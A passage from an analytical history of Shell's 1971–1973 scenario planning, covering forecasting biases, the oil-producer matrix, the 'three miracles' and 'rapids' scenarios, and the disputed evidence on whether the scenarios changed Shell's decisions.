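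They also suggest how a choice can turn into a belief. People like to think of themselves as competent, so they look for reasons why their past decisions were right and tend to discount contrary information. A board that has just paid for a refinery has a motive to believe that motorists will want the petrol. This is plausible, but the questionnaire results don't establish that boards behave this way.

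An article in the *Sloan Management Review*, also titled *Scenario Planning*, argues that managers predict too little change because they anchor on the past or the present, struggle to give unfamiliar possibilities their proper weight, and are overconfident. It presents these as theoretical arguments, not as measurements of managers. The arguments explain only official futures that resemble the present. The American health companies that planned around President Clinton's insurance reform, by contrast, expected a great deal of change. Anchoring cannot explain why one company expects continuity and another expects upheaval if any expectation, including one based on the reform bill, counts as an anchor.

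### Causes inside the company

Wack paid more attention to the conditions in which managers worked. His evidence is an insider's account of one company, and he had no company without those conditions to compare it with. But his account covers much that the experiments leave out.

Managers trusted forecasts because they were usually right, and an ordinary year gave a company no reason to stop using them. Even the American forecasters who predicted growth for 1982, when a deep slump followed, had a good record in calmer years. The journalist Warren Brookes compared that miss to forecasting partly cloudy weather and getting ten inches of snow. The forecasters had been too pessimistic about the recovery during the 1980 recession, and a year later they were too optimistic about the coming slump. They seem to have relied too heavily on recent conditions, whether good or bad.

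Shell's managers had also gained their experience in calm times, when demand was rising steadily, so their long record of good decisions was little evidence of how they would manage without growth. Wack observed that managers with such a record may see nothing relevant to them in a scenario. The same managers who were conventional about markets were bold about drilling, and regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what was underground. A general preference for the status quo would not explain this difference. Wack's explanation is that geology gave them theories and past cases for judging a drilling risk, while the first scenarios gave them nothing comparable for judging the world outside the company.

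Another cause was people projecting their own values onto others. Expecting oil supplies to grow steadily meant assuming that producer countries would willingly run down their reserves and put the surplus money in the bank, where inflation would erode its value. Wack called this "a kind of Western cultural imperialism", because it assumed that producers shared consumers' priorities. He thought Japanese buyers would make a similar mistake in a shortage by expecting the multinational oil companies to look after only their home countries, as they expected Japanese companies to do. People can make this mistake without being attached to the present, by not asking what the other side wants.

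Finally, a decentralised company needs its managers to share a view of the world. Shell had operating companies from Canada to Australia, and Wack warned that without a common view their separate decisions would amount to "management anarchy". He wanted to use scenarios to spread a new view, but the same need helps explain why the old one lasted. Suppose the people who order tankers, build refineries and open petrol stations all plan for growth. A refinery manager who privately expects a shortage and holds back will leave the tankers with nowhere to unload, and will get the blame if the shortage comes late. An official future can therefore survive even when many managers doubt it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that a manager who reverses an earlier decision may appear to admit it was a poor one.

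If this is right, correcting each manager's judgment separately would not be enough. The doubters would also have to learn that others shared their doubts, and agree on something else to plan by.

### When to start from the present

Starting from the present is often right. Tversky and Kahneman describe the mental shortcuts they studied as generally useful, and today's oil price is a better guide to next month's than a number from a wheel of fortune. Wack quotes the sociologist William Ogburn's remark that "revolutions are rare and evolution is the rule".

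Famous failures of imagination exaggerate how often people go wrong by expecting things to stay the same. The *Sloan Management Review* article opens with Newton Baker, the US Secretary of War, who was so sure that aircraft could not sink a battleship that he offered to stand on the bridge while a general tried. People remember Baker because he was wrong, but they don't quote the many officials who must have dismissed inventions that came to nothing.

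People can also be quite good at judging how long familiar things will last. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* found that people's predictions of such things as human life spans and films' box-office takings came close to those of a sound statistical method. The right prediction depends on the kind of thing. A man of 90 probably has only a few years left, while a cathedral that has stood for 90 years could easily stand for several hundred more. An oil concession has a fixed end date, so anyone who expects it to continue beyond that date is predicting that a government will renew it.

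The past can also give planners a better starting point than the latest figure. According to the *Sloan Management Review* article, most companies do not plan for as much turmoil as they have seen in the previous ten years. Looking back can tie planners to old trends, but it can also show them how much those trends varied. A planner who starts from the usual size of past surprises as well as the current price still assumes that the future will resemble the past, but will end up with a wider range.

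The assumption that a trend will continue can be good enough for next year's budget but too weak to justify building a refinery. Suppose the trend has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each year, whatever happened the year before. It then has a 95 per cent chance of lasting through next year, a 77 per cent chance of lasting the five years needed to open a refinery, and only a 46 per cent chance of lasting the fifteen years needed to pay for one.

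People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was nine-tenths red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 per cent chance of success and the single draw had 50. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people anchoring on the 90 per cent chance of each draw and adjusting too little for having to succeed seven times. In the same way, a director who knows that demand for oil has grown in nearly every year since the war could overestimate the chance that it will grow in each of the next fifteen.

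## How Shell's planners built scenarios against the official future, 1971 to 1973

Shell's managers expected the company to go on finding oil, building refineries, ordering tankers and winning customers, as it had for twenty years. Each step depended on the one before it, and the first depended on producer governments letting the oil flow. Wilkinson and Kupers think this outlook was particularly hard to change because managers rarely stated it. Shell had two parent companies, two headquarters and a committee of managing directors instead of a chief executive, so important decisions needed consensus, and people rarely reopen questions they already agree on.

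The planners made three attempts to change the official future, in 1971, 1972 and 1973. Wack gives the fullest account, but he was describing his own work more than a decade later. Other accounts differ from his on dates and on the number of scenarios, though the evidence favours him on several of these points.

### The scenarios of 1971

By mid-1971, Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, had sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios. Around then, Jimmy Davidson, who now ran planning for the whole company, brought Wack over from Paris to get those executives to pay attention. Wilkinson and Kupers say the team completed its first formal round of scenarios in November.

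Wack lists four:

| Scenario | What the planners assumed | What followed for oil |
|---|---|---|
| I (surprise-free) | The world develops as in the old six-year plans | Demand keeps growing |
| II | Producer governments triple their tax take when they renegotiate the Teheran agreement in 1975 | Economies slow down and demand weakens |
| III | Economies grow half as fast as in Scenario I, with more protectionism and more interest in leisure | Weak demand limits price rises and governments' take |
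| IV | Consumers turn to coal and nuclear power | Oil loses part of its market |

Turnbull, relying on a recent biography of Wack, counts only three scenarios, which he says Wack presented in June 1971. His list has nothing like Scenario III, and it places the threefold rise in tax in the surprise-free scenario. Wack is probably right that there were four, because Jefferson describes a "Scenario IV" from 1971 in which energy demand was 22 per cent lower than in two of the other scenarios and 15 per cent lower than in the remaining one. The planners may also have shown three scenarios in June and had a fourth by November.

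Wack and Turnbull agree that the presentation achieved very little. The scenarios were good by the usual standards, since they covered a wide range of futures and each was internally consistent. But a director deciding whether to approve a refinery would have found reason to build it in Scenario I and reason not to in Scenario III, with no help in choosing between them. Wack says that managers at many companies respond to such scenarios by asking "So what!", and that the planners then give up and blame the managers for being unable to cope with uncertainty. He thought Shell's managers could cope with it, since they gambled on drilling all the time. The problem, in his view, was that the planners had given them "raw uncertainties" without any theory for judging them.

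Another weakness of the design was that Scenarios II, III and IV each start from the official future and change one obvious thing: the tax, the growth rate or the fuel. A manager could treat each one as a variation on the usual plan and then return to that plan. Herman Kahn had argued that the interesting cases are those in which several things change at once.

Wack still thought the first set had been necessary. When the planners worked through all four scenarios, they noticed that some developments occurred in every one, and that some which had seemed possible could not happen. He concluded that a first set is meant to help planners understand the system, and that they should not expect anyone to act on it.

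### Predetermined elements

The planners next had to separate what was already settled from what was still open. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that had already happened, or almost certainly would, but whose consequences had not yet unfolded. His example was a flood on the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, the water will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares who hears about the rain has roughly a week to prepare.

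Wack warned that a planner can seldom find enough predetermined elements to justify a single forecast. He also thought most mistakes in studies of the future come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning, so in 1972 much of the team's work was to look more closely at who bought and sold oil.

The consuming countries were already committed to needing much more oil. For many years their imports had grown by about a million barrels a day each year, and then for a long period by about two million. The planners expected the annual increase to become much larger in the mid-1970s. In the United States, domestic oil production had peaked. Natural gas had met the extra demand for energy until 1972, when its output levelled off because regulators held the price down. Mining companies were not opening new coal reserves because they expected nuclear power to replace coal, but there were too few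 working nuclear plants to meet the demand, so the country needed to import more oil. American energy demand was growing by only 3 or 4 per cent a year, but the total was so large that this still required a great deal of oil.

Japan's industrial production rose from 40 per cent of Britain's in 1953 to more than double Britain's in 1970. As its economy grew by 11 or 12 per cent a year, its demand for oil rose by about 20 per cent a year, fast enough to double in less than four years.

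Supply was harder to treat as predetermined, because governments could choose how much oil to sell. The planners could treat a shortage as predetermined only if they could show that the producers had good reasons not to pump as much as consumers wanted.

### What each producer wanted

Shell's planners studied the producer countries one at a time, asking how much oil each had and how much money it could use. Wack called a country's ability to spend its oil revenue productively at home its absorptive capacity. A country with many people to support and a great deal to build has a high absorptive capacity, while one with a small population soon runs out of useful things to buy.

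Saudi Arabia was the most important case. The oil companies' logic implied that it would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. The planners calculated that in every scenario except the low-growth one, this would bring in more money than the Saudi government could sensibly spend, even if it tolerated some surplus. The surplus would lose value to inflation in foreign banks, whereas oil left in the ground would probably become more valuable. Sheikh Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, said much the same in public, and Wack quotes him from the trade newsletter *Platt's Oilgram* of 10 February 1972, seven months before the planners presented their next scenarios.

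An attentive reader of the trade press could therefore have reached the same conclusion about Saudi Arabia. According to strategy+business, Wack and Newland believed that everybody in the industry already knew the old arrangements in the Arab world were ending, and that nobody was prepared to act. Turnbull adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. Shell's planners mainly contributed a way to compare the countries, so that nobody could assume one of them would make up for another.

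They did this with a matrix of reserves against absorptive capacity. The table shows three groups from the matrix and why each would fail to supply the growth Shell expected.

| Oil reserves | Absorptive capacity | Countries | Why they would not supply the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Limited | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi | They could not use the extra money |
| Limited | Ample | Indonesia, Algeria, Venezuela | They did not have the extra oil |
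| Limited | Limited | Libya, Qatar | They had neither the oil nor a use for the money |

Shell's official future depended on a large oil producer with ample reserves and absorptive capacity, and Wack says there was none. If Indonesia, with its large population and great need for funds, had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, demand might have kept growing as in Scenario I.

Iran, Iraq and Nigeria are harder to place. Wack put them in a fourth group, while Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell*, says the scenarios drew attention to Iran as a country that, like Saudi Arabia, could not absorb its oil revenue at home. According to Wack, the planners expected oil companies to find more oil in Iran than they pumped for the first five years, and less for the next five. In all the 1971 scenarios, the number of years that Iran's reserves would last at the current rate of production fell quickly. At some point its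 government would seek a higher price for its oil instead of selling more, and might also cut output. Wack saw no hostility to the West in this and wrote that "if we were Iranian, we would behave the same way". Nigeria's willingness to produce depended on how much new oil the companies found. The claim that no country had both the oil and the motive is therefore less secure for these three than for Saudi Arabia, though none of them could have filled the gap alone.

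The planners used the matrix to predict, but Andersson found that between 1971 and 1974 they also saw scenarios as a way to devise a response to OPEC that would exploit the different interests of its Middle Eastern and African members.

### The six scenarios of September 1972

Wack presented the results to Shell's top management in September 1972. Those who attended remembered an "enthralling three-hour performance", according to Shell's anniversary history. He showed six scenarios as a river that forked into two streams, each of which divided into three. Oil ran short in the A family of scenarios, while there was somehow enough in the B family.

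The planners timed the shortage in the A family to coincide with the renegotiation of the Teheran agreement in 1975. By 1976, they reckoned, most producers would be pumping as much as they technically could, and the rest would not want to pump more because they could not use the revenue. Prices would therefore rise substantially by the end of 1975. The three A scenarios differed in how the consuming countries responded. In A1, private companies dealt with the shortage through the market. In A2, the *dirigiste* (state-directed) scenario, governments intervened. Wilkinson and Kupers mention subsidies for the energy industry, limits on consumption and encouragement to save energy. In A3, nobody found a solution, and an energy crisis followed.

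Turnbull instead describes the third outcome as one in which the state and the market together solve the crisis. He says he could not find the original report and worked from a summary in an October 1974 document. The evidence from the time supports Wack. Jefferson quotes from Shell's January 1973 scenario book, in which the scenario with the highest oil price is titled "Energy Crisis". Wilkinson and Kupers summarise a "Crisis Scenario" from the same month, in which a late response to the shortage sends prices spiralling and producer governments nationalise the industry.

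The highest price in the January book was $6.15 a barrel, more than twice the ceiling that Shell's forecasters had set for 1975 two years earlier. Even this worst case was little more than half the $11 that oil reached in the crisis. Strategy+business reports that the planners were warning of prices as high as $10 during 1972 and early 1973. They may have said so in conversation, but the book is better evidence of what they were willing to put in writing. The planners had persuaded managers not to expect a future like the present, but their own price estimates seem to have stayed rather close to the current price.

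The A family was so far from what managers expected that the planners doubted anyone would listen, so they also wrote the B family. Wack called the B scenarios "challenge scenarios". Each one spelled out what would have to be true for the official future to come about, so that managers could see how unlikely it was.

In B1 the world avoided a shortage because its economies grew slowly for ten years. This had seemed believable during the downturn of 1971, but by September 1972 a boom was on the way. The planners also thought that governments and voters in industrial countries would not accept a decade of rising unemployment and would seek growth almost regardless of the consequences.

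In scenario B2, the world muddled through. Oil producers were accommodating in return for concessions from consumers, and consumers had the foresight to cut their oil use at once. Wack admits that the planners "couldn't rationally justify" B2, but they included it because the worst does not always happen. Shell later asked its main downstream companies, which refined and sold the oil, to test their existing strategies against two of the A scenarios, then use B2 to check how much the results depended on things going badly.

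Wack later thought the set was clumsy because six scenarios were far too many and labels such as A2 and B3 didn't describe what drove each one.

### The three miracles

B3 was the scenario closest to what Shell's managers believed. In this scenario, demand grew as forecast until 1985, the producers met all of it, and the company kept expanding. The planners found that this would require three things, each so unlikely that they called B3 the "three-miracles" scenario.

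The first miracle was geological. To meet the demand forecast for 1985, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada together 6 million. The planners already thought the Saudi government would refuse to pump even 20 million. Much of the oil was also still undiscovered. Shell's exploration and production staff estimated a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province (a region with its own geology and fields), but only a very small chance of finding them in every province at once.

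Wack does not give a figure for that small chance. As an illustration, take three provinces and assume that success in one has no bearing on success in the others:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If each province has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding in all three is 2.7 per cent. With four provinces it would be 0.8 per cent. Independence is doubtful, because better surveying methods or a higher oil price would improve the odds everywhere. If finds tend to occur together, the combined chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 30 per cent, the chance of success in a single province.

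A 30 per cent chance is not bad in oil exploration, and a manager who looked at each province separately could have felt fairly comfortable about all of them. People generally overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, as Bar-Hillel's experiment with the marbles showed. Multiplying the chances exposes the mistake, and the 30 per cent figure came from Shell's own explorers, whose estimates the managers used whenever they decided where to drill. B3 put part of the official future in the geological terms these managers trusted, which the planners had not done in 1971.

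The second miracle, a political one, required every major producer to run down its reserves as fast as consumers wished, including countries that had no use for the money. After the work on Saudi Arabia and Iran, Wack found that even the most expansion-minded managers could not believe this would happen.

The third miracle B3 needed was a run of years with no war in the Middle East, no natural disaster, and no rise in demand above its trend. In earlier small crises, someone had always had spare capacity, and extra oil had reached the market quickly. In B3, the producers would already be pumping everything they could. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, thirteen months after the presentation.

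Growth could continue undisturbed only if all three miracles happened, so the planners could be confident that trouble was coming without knowing what would cause it. This was much safer than predicting a particular war or embargo. The same reasoning did not justify confidence in the details of the A family, because a shortage that began in 1975, when one agreement was due for renegotiation, also required several things to happen on schedule. The crisis came two years early.

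B3 is open to two objections. The 43 million barrels were necessary only if demand grew as forecast, and the planners had taken that growth from the same kind of projection they were criticising. After prices rose, consumers used much less oil than the industry had forecast, even as late as 1978. A shortage was therefore less certain in the long run than the arithmetic suggested, though the official future was still wrong, because it assumed that growth would continue.

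The other objection is that almost any detailed future looks unlikely once someone lists everything it requires. A hostile planner could have discredited A1 by listing the conditions under which private companies would solve a world energy shortage unaided. The B family tested the A family to some extent, because any one of the three B scenarios would have averted the disruption. But the planners considered one of the three impossible and another unjustifiable, so the test was not very severe. It would have been fairest to list the conditions for every scenario, including those the planners believed.

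### The rapids

The 1972 scenarios interested people, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them. The planners had been trying to write a document that would not embarrass them when they later compared it with events. Wack decided that this was the wrong aim, and they set out instead to change how managers pictured the oil business.

By 1973 the planners regarded the disruption as predetermined. They thought that, whatever else happened, prices would rise rapidly during the 1970s and producers would hold back oil for political reasons, even though there was plenty in the ground. They did not know when this would begin, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. Wack made the same distinction in his 1985 sequel, "Shooting the Rapids". In a passage that Fosbrook quotes, he wrote that the economic disruption was predetermined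 and that "uncertain were the reactions to it".

The planners redrew the river with the B branch dammed. The economic boom had ruled out B1. They rejected B2 because they had concluded, after talking to governments, that none would act until the crisis had arrived, and B3 still depended on miracles. On the new chart, a calm stretch called the "traditional environment" led into rapids and then into a "new habitat". The rapids represented higher oil prices, limits on production, faster inflation, slower growth and balance-of-payments problems. Fosbrook says that the 1973 scenarios included an oil price crash, but the Wack article that Fosbrook cites has no such scenario, and a crash would contradict the article's central claim that prices were bound to rise.

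To help managers build a new picture, the planners explained why the old one would not come back. One reason was that even a wartime-style crash programme to develop other fuels would produce nothing before the 1980s. Coal and nuclear power could replace oil in power stations and large factories, but the oil producers did not mind losing those low-value markets. Replacing oil in heating meant turning coal into gas or electricity, which wasted energy and was expensive, and replacing it in transport would cost even more.

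Another reason was that the main oil exporters, Wack argued, would for some years respond to higher prices by selling less oil, whereas producers of most goods sell more when prices rise. He called this negative supply elasticity. A government that can usefully spend $5 billion a year must sell 2.5 billion barrels to raise the money at $2 a barrel, but only 500 million at $10. A manager who expected higher prices to bring out more oil would misjudge how long a shortage could last and how severe it could become.

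The planners also considered accidents, both political and physical. Wack compared the oil business to building a roof in the Philippines, where the weather is usually pleasant but typhoons come often enough that the builder knows one will eventually test the roof.

Shell's companies operated in countries that would react differently to the oil shock, so the planners described two pure types of government. One would let prices rise and leave the adjustment to the market, while the other would intervene with taxes, regulations and support for particular fuels. The planners expected West Germany to be closer to the first type and France to the second, though no country would fit either completely. They also ran three simulations, with the oil shock arriving before, during or after an ordinary economic downturn. These led Shell to prepare for a deeper slump than it would otherwise have expected.

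The planners warned the upstream managers, who found and pumped the oil, that they were about to lose most of their concessions. They told the downstream managers that their business was about to become a low-growth industry, in which rising demand would no longer make up for opening a refinery too early.

### Phantom scenarios

This message came in late 1972 and early 1973, when economies were growing faster than at any time since the Korean War and executives were understandably reluctant to stop building refineries and tankers. The planners responded with two phantom scenarios, so called because they considered them illusions. The disruption came five years late in the first and fifteen years late in the second. The planners believed such a delay could happen only if a region that could absorb the revenue turned out to have reserves as large as the Middle East's, or if consuming countries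 seized control of the producers by political or military means, and they ruled out both possibilities.

Shell's planners included the phantom scenarios to measure what Wack called "regret," or how sorry Shell would be if it prepared for a disruption that then did not arrive for five or fifteen years. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the result of a company's choice and the best result it could have achieved had it known what was coming.

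Wack gives no figures for the delays, but he chose them to match the time it took to bring a facility into service and the time it took to pay for one. Suppose, for example, that in 1973 Shell cancels a refinery that would have taken five years to build. Shell has little to regret if the disruption arrives in 1978, because the refinery would have opened just as demand stopped growing. But if the disruption arrives in 1988, the refinery would have had ten years of rising sales, and cancelling it was probably a mistake. A five-year delay would matter more if Shell had instead prepared by selling petrol stations that could have kept making money until 1978.

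A manager who thought the planners were alarmist could use the phantom scenarios to estimate the cost of acting on their warning if it proved wrong. If cancelling the refinery cost little even when the disruption came five years late, the manager could support cancelling it without being convinced that the planners were right about 1975. This was an improvement on 1971, when each scenario had pointed to a different decision and the planners had no way of comparing them.

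Sources disagree about when Shell's planners came up with "the rapids" and who named them. Wack places the rapids in 1973, while Andersson says that the planners began work on them in 1971. Jefferson, who joined the team in January 1974, says that the planners first used the term in the scenario book of October 1974 and that his colleague Gareth Price thought of it. Turnbull's copy of the river diagram comes from the same book. Strategy+business credits the name to Wack and dates it to 1975.

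This matters because a chart drawn in 1974 could have explained the crisis but not warned anyone about it. Jefferson's evidence on the name is the most specific, so the word "rapids" may well date from after the embargo, but the ideas are probably older. Shell's planners wrote in 1972 that a sharp price rise "may take place at any moment in the next few years", and Wilkinson and Kupers record two further scenarios about an energy shortage some nine months after those of January 1973. The phantom scenarios would also have been pointless after October 1973, because they dealt with the cost of preparing too early for a crisis that had by then happened. It seems more likely that the planners wrote them before the crisis than that Wack added them to the story later.

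### What became of the surprise-free scenario

Wack thought a set of scenarios had to include the future that managers expected, though people who retell this history usually describe scenarios as a way of getting rid of it. The surprise-free scenario "rarely comes to pass", he wrote, but managers who see only alien futures feel threatened and reject the whole exercise. Wilkinson and Kupers quote his comparison with feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish and within its reach. He saw the wish for continuity as a weakness shared well beyond oil executives. "Deep in our hearts, we would all choose a scenario with no surprises," he said, in a remark that Shell's history reprints.

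The managers' expectations stayed in the scenario set from 1971 to 1973, but their position weakened each year. In 1971 they were Scenario I, on equal terms with the others. In 1972 they were B3, which depended on the three miracles. In 1973 they appeared only in the phantom scenarios, which the chart labels as five and fifteen more years of "surprise-free evolution" before the rapids.

Wack writes that the planners' next step in 1973 was "to make the disruption into our surprise-free scenario". He now used the term both for what managers had always expected and for what the planners themselves expected. The planners wanted everyone at Shell to take the shortage for granted rather than treat it as one possibility among several, and the remaining scenarios were about how governments would cope with it.

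In 1972, Wack called the A family of scenarios the most likely outcome. He wrote of the 1973 disruption that "we knew it would happen". In May 1973 the planners issued a 38-page study, *The Impact on the World Economy of Developments in the Market for Oil*, with only one scenario. Jefferson notes that they called it "an extreme assumption" while urging governments to give it their immediate attention. These examples are hard to reconcile with the usual account of Shell's method. Newland and Wack supposedly asked only that scenarios be plausible, and Wilkinson and Kupers say that the company generally avoided preferring one to another.

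The planners had good reasons for narrowing the range. A company deciding about refineries cannot give equal weight to every imaginable future, and if the set always includes a scenario that lets managers avoid change, they will be tempted to choose it. The planners had also examined their expected future much more thoroughly than the managers had examined the old one. They had stated its assumptions, named two developments that could delay it and worked out the cost of acting too early.

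The managers had not done that work. Wack wanted them to, and insisted that they were responsible for building a new picture of the world and that planners could only supply good materials. He was also proud that Shell companies "from Finland to New Zealand" came to know what the rapids meant. But a manager in New Zealand could learn the word from head office and plan by it without asking how much money Saudi Arabia could spend, just as an earlier manager could plan by the six-year forecast without asking who would supply the oil.

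## Whether scenarios change what organisations do

Managers can learn to discuss a scenario without changing what they build. Wack estimated that at most a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. That is a modest claim for the exercise that made scenario planning famous, although he had some reason to play down the earlier work when he explained his change of approach.

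Historians and former Shell staff have long argued about what the scenarios did for the company. Their accounts cover real investments over many years, but nobody can say what Shell would have done without the scenarios. Researchers have also run a few experiments on scenario exercises. These make comparisons easier, but most used students, and none shows what happened to a company years later.

### Shell's results and decisions

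People who argue that the scenarios worked usually point to Shell's finances. Art Kleiner writes in strategy+business that Forbes called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s because its finances were relatively weak, and that Shell later became one of the industry's two breakout leaders, along with Exxon. He gives the energy-crisis scenarios some of the credit. He says that during 1972 and early 1973 Shell began to bring back ordinary cost-saving measures it had dropped in the boom years, and that this put it in a good position when oil prices rose.

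Shell's rise is weak evidence that scenarios change what organisations do. Exxon did as well without Wack's scenarios. The big oil companies also made very large profits from the price rise, which a later Shell paper called the "OPEC gift". And in 1971 Shell and Esso, a part of Exxon, discovered the Brent field in the North Sea, which became far more valuable once oil was expensive. A better test would compare the third of Shell that acted on the scenarios with the two-thirds that did not, since both faced the same crisis under the same owners.

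Some individual decisions are easier to trace. According to Jefferson, Jimmy Davidson, who ran Shell's planning, later credited Newland's team with the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. Turnbull lists some of these investments, which began in 1967: nuclear fuel reprocessing, centrifuges for enriching uranium, South African coal mines and the mining group Billiton. But Shell did not complete its first formal round of scenarios until 1971. If the planners prompted the early investments, they did so through Newland's long-range study of the year 2000, before Wack joined the London team.

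Shell's best-documented nuclear investment dates from the scenario years, and it went badly. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear subsidiary, which had a design for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Jefferson traces the purchase to the planners' work of 1971, which suggested that expensive oil would encourage nuclear power. Shell eventually concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. The planners' work clearly influenced the purchase, but Shell might have been better off if it hadn't. The best defence of the purchase is that it insured Shell against oil losing its market, which could have been worth doing even though the investment failed.

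In most of Jefferson's other examples, Shell decided not to spend money. In 1975 its chemicals business was considering a major expansion because sales had picked up. Jefferson, with help from the scenario work, persuaded its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. In 1981 senior managers wanted Shell's refinery planners to produce a case for expansion, and Jefferson talked them out of it using "Hard Times", a scenario in which the oil price rose sharply and then fell. These are an insider's memories of personal successes, but they are specific, and they suggest that the old expectation of growth had returned to parts of Shell within two years of the crisis.

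### What the archives show

Bretton Fosbrook, who wrote the dissertation on corporate scenarios, doubts that Wack's work affected Shell's operations. In Turnbull's summary of the argument, the famous version of the story comes more from business schools than from business history. On this account, Wack promoted himself, and his colleague Napier Collyns and the journalist Kleiner later added to his reputation. If so, Kleiner's article is partly evidence of how that reputation grew.

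Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts did influence the company. In the clearest example, Wack recorded with satisfaction that Shell's leaders had decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries about what might be coming. In the autumn of 1971 Shell's British chairman, David Barran, told the prime minister, Edward Heath, to expect "a major world energy crisis between ten and twenty-five years from now".

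The Central Policy Review Staff, the government's think tank, was receptive to the warning. Its head, Victor Rothschild, had recently retired as Shell's research director, and some of its staff were on loan from Shell. In May 1973 the think tank produced three oil-price scenarios called "Easy", "Scarce" and "Crisis", with prices of up to $3.75, $6 and $9 a barrel. The Department of Trade and Industry was still predicting that prices would fall. In December, two months into the crisis, Davidson went to Whitehall to present Shell's proposals. He later recalled that the head of the Civil Service slept through most of the talk.

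This shows that Shell's leaders took the planners seriously enough to lobby a prime minister, and that the scenarios spread beyond the company. It does not fully answer Fosbrook's doubt about operations. The evidence on refineries and tankers is still mostly what Wack, Davidson and Jefferson remembered.

### Others who saw the crisis coming

Shell's planners were also less unusual than the legend suggests. In *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), the historian Nuno Luis Madureira compares them with James Akins, the director of fuels and energy at the US State Department. Akins spoke fluent Arabic and knew Middle Eastern governments well. He reasoned that pumping more oil no longer served their interests, because they were earning more than they could use, inflation and a falling dollar were reducing the value of the money, and American support for Israel was straining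 relations. Shell reached a similar conclusion from its matrix of reserves and absorptive capacity, but Akins got there by studying recent history, without writing scenarios.

Akins and Shell made similar mistakes. Neither knew when the crisis would start. By Madureira's account, both expected Gulf oil to reach about $5 a barrel by 1975 and $7 or $8 by 1985, and nobody came close to predicting a fourfold jump within months. Both also missed the recession and inflation that followed. But they did much better than the expert committees that expected prices of $3 to $4.50 in 1985.

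Madureira thinks Akins and the Shell planners succeeded because they combined economics, international relations and knowledge of the oil business. The CIA divided its analysts into offices by discipline, and missed both the preparations for war and the change in Saudi attitudes. On this view, Shell's advantage came from asking what the producers wanted and looking for the answer in several fields. Writing scenarios may have encouraged the planners to do that, but it was evidently not the only way to arrive at such an analysis.

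Scholars also disagree about what caused the crisis, which makes it hard to say how far it proved the planners right. Some stress the decision by Egypt and Saudi Arabia to use oil as a weapon in the war with Israel. Some economists argue that the price had to rise anyway, because long-term agreements had held it down while demand boomed. A third explanation is that governments began to conserve their oil after taking control of it. Wack's reasoning fits the last two explanations well. If the Egyptian and Saudi decision was decisive, the planners were right that trouble was coming but gave too little weight to what set it off.

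Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked for Shell, interviewed nearly every surviving member of its scenario operation and wrote that they had "no solid examples" of the company anticipating events better than its rivals. They do think one benefit was speed. When the embargo came, the managing directors had already discussed something like it, so they could go straight to deciding what to do.

### Scenarios that promote a future

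In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson argues that Shell used scenarios both to prepare its own managers and to shape what other people expected. From 1967 to the 1990s, the scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of free markets and influential multinational companies with a world of chaos and decline under state control. If she is right, scenario planning can create official futures as well as challenge them.

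The pattern is clearest in the 1967 exercise. In one scenario, the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, there was no general shortage of raw materials, and multinational companies dominated trade by the end of the century, while the Third World was frustrated but powerless. In another, the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments regulated the oil industry, and the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them. An oil executive would readily have preferred the first.

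Some of Shell's papers support this reading. One describes the scenarios' purpose as creating "an inner image of future success for the corporation" that planners could spread among managers. According to scenarios for the Netherlands, it was in Shell's interest to bring about a society that no longer rejected growth and in which private companies, rather than the government, created a "feeling of progress". A 1979 paper on large industrial projects discusses ways to overcome local resistance, partly by involving people in the planning.

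The British think tank's price scenarios show how a government can adopt a company's view of the future. The prices resembled those Barran had warned Heath about, but the think tank presented them as the government's own findings, so a minister reading them in 1973 had less reason to ask what an oil company might gain from the forecast. Shell wanted governments to help protect its business, ideally without regulating it too closely, and it encouraged them to save energy to reduce OPEC's power over them.

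But Andersson's account fits some of the scenarios better than others. Even in 1967 it was the gloomy scenario that made an impression inside Shell. In 1974 the company wrote another pair with almost the same names, and Jefferson says most of the team found the gloomy one more realistic. An oil company's self-interest also does not make its warning wrong. The trade department had no oil to sell, and its forecast of falling prices was much worse than Shell's.

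Whether a promoted future becomes an official future depends on who believes it and plans by it. The Belle Epoque would have been publicity if Shell's managers had wanted only the public to believe in it. Jefferson reports that Wack and Newland took the 1974 version seriously. This is more worrying because their job was to question what everyone else at Shell expected.

### What the planners missed and the directors ignored

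On a transatlantic flight in March 1976, Jefferson had a hunch that opposition to the Shah of Iran would eventually bring him down. Only one colleague on the scenario team, Hans DuMoulin, agreed. Jefferson calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" and says they took too little notice of the risks in the Middle East. The Shah fell in the revolution of 1979, and oil rose to as much as $37 a barrel.

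Kleiner lists the 1979 price shock among the events that scenarios warned Shell about. This is true in a weak sense, since a scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. Jefferson is defending a personal hunch, and one good hunch doesn't prove that Wack and Newland were careless. But they had studied Iran closely in 1972 to work out how much oil its government would want to sell, and by Jefferson's account they paid less attention to whether that government would last.

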